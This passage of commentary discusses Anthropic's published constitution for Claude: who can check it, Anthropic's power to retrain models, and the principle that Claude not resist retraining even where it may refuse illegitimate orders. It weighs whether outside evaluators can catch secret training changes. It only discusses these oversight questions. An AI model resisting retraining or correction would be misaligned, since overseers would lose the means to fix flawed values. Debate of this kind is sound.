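Anthropic publishes the constitution, so anyone can compare it with what Claude does in public. Outsiders can't do the same for models that only the company uses, and Anthropic has said that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic can also rewrite the document and train the next model on the new version. Anthropic asks Claude in the constitution not to undermine this kind of retraining, with good reason, since nobody yet knows how to make sure a model's values are right. This means Claude may refuse an illegitimate order but is not supposed to resist being retrained into a model that would obey it.

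The rule should still restrain a customer, or an employee who can use Claude but can't change it. It restrains Anthropic's leaders only as long as they keep it or the staff who would have to retrain Claude are willing to object. Someone from outside would have to watch the training to catch a secret change. Amodei's original proposal for embedded evaluators included examining how companies train their models, but the evaluators are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them.
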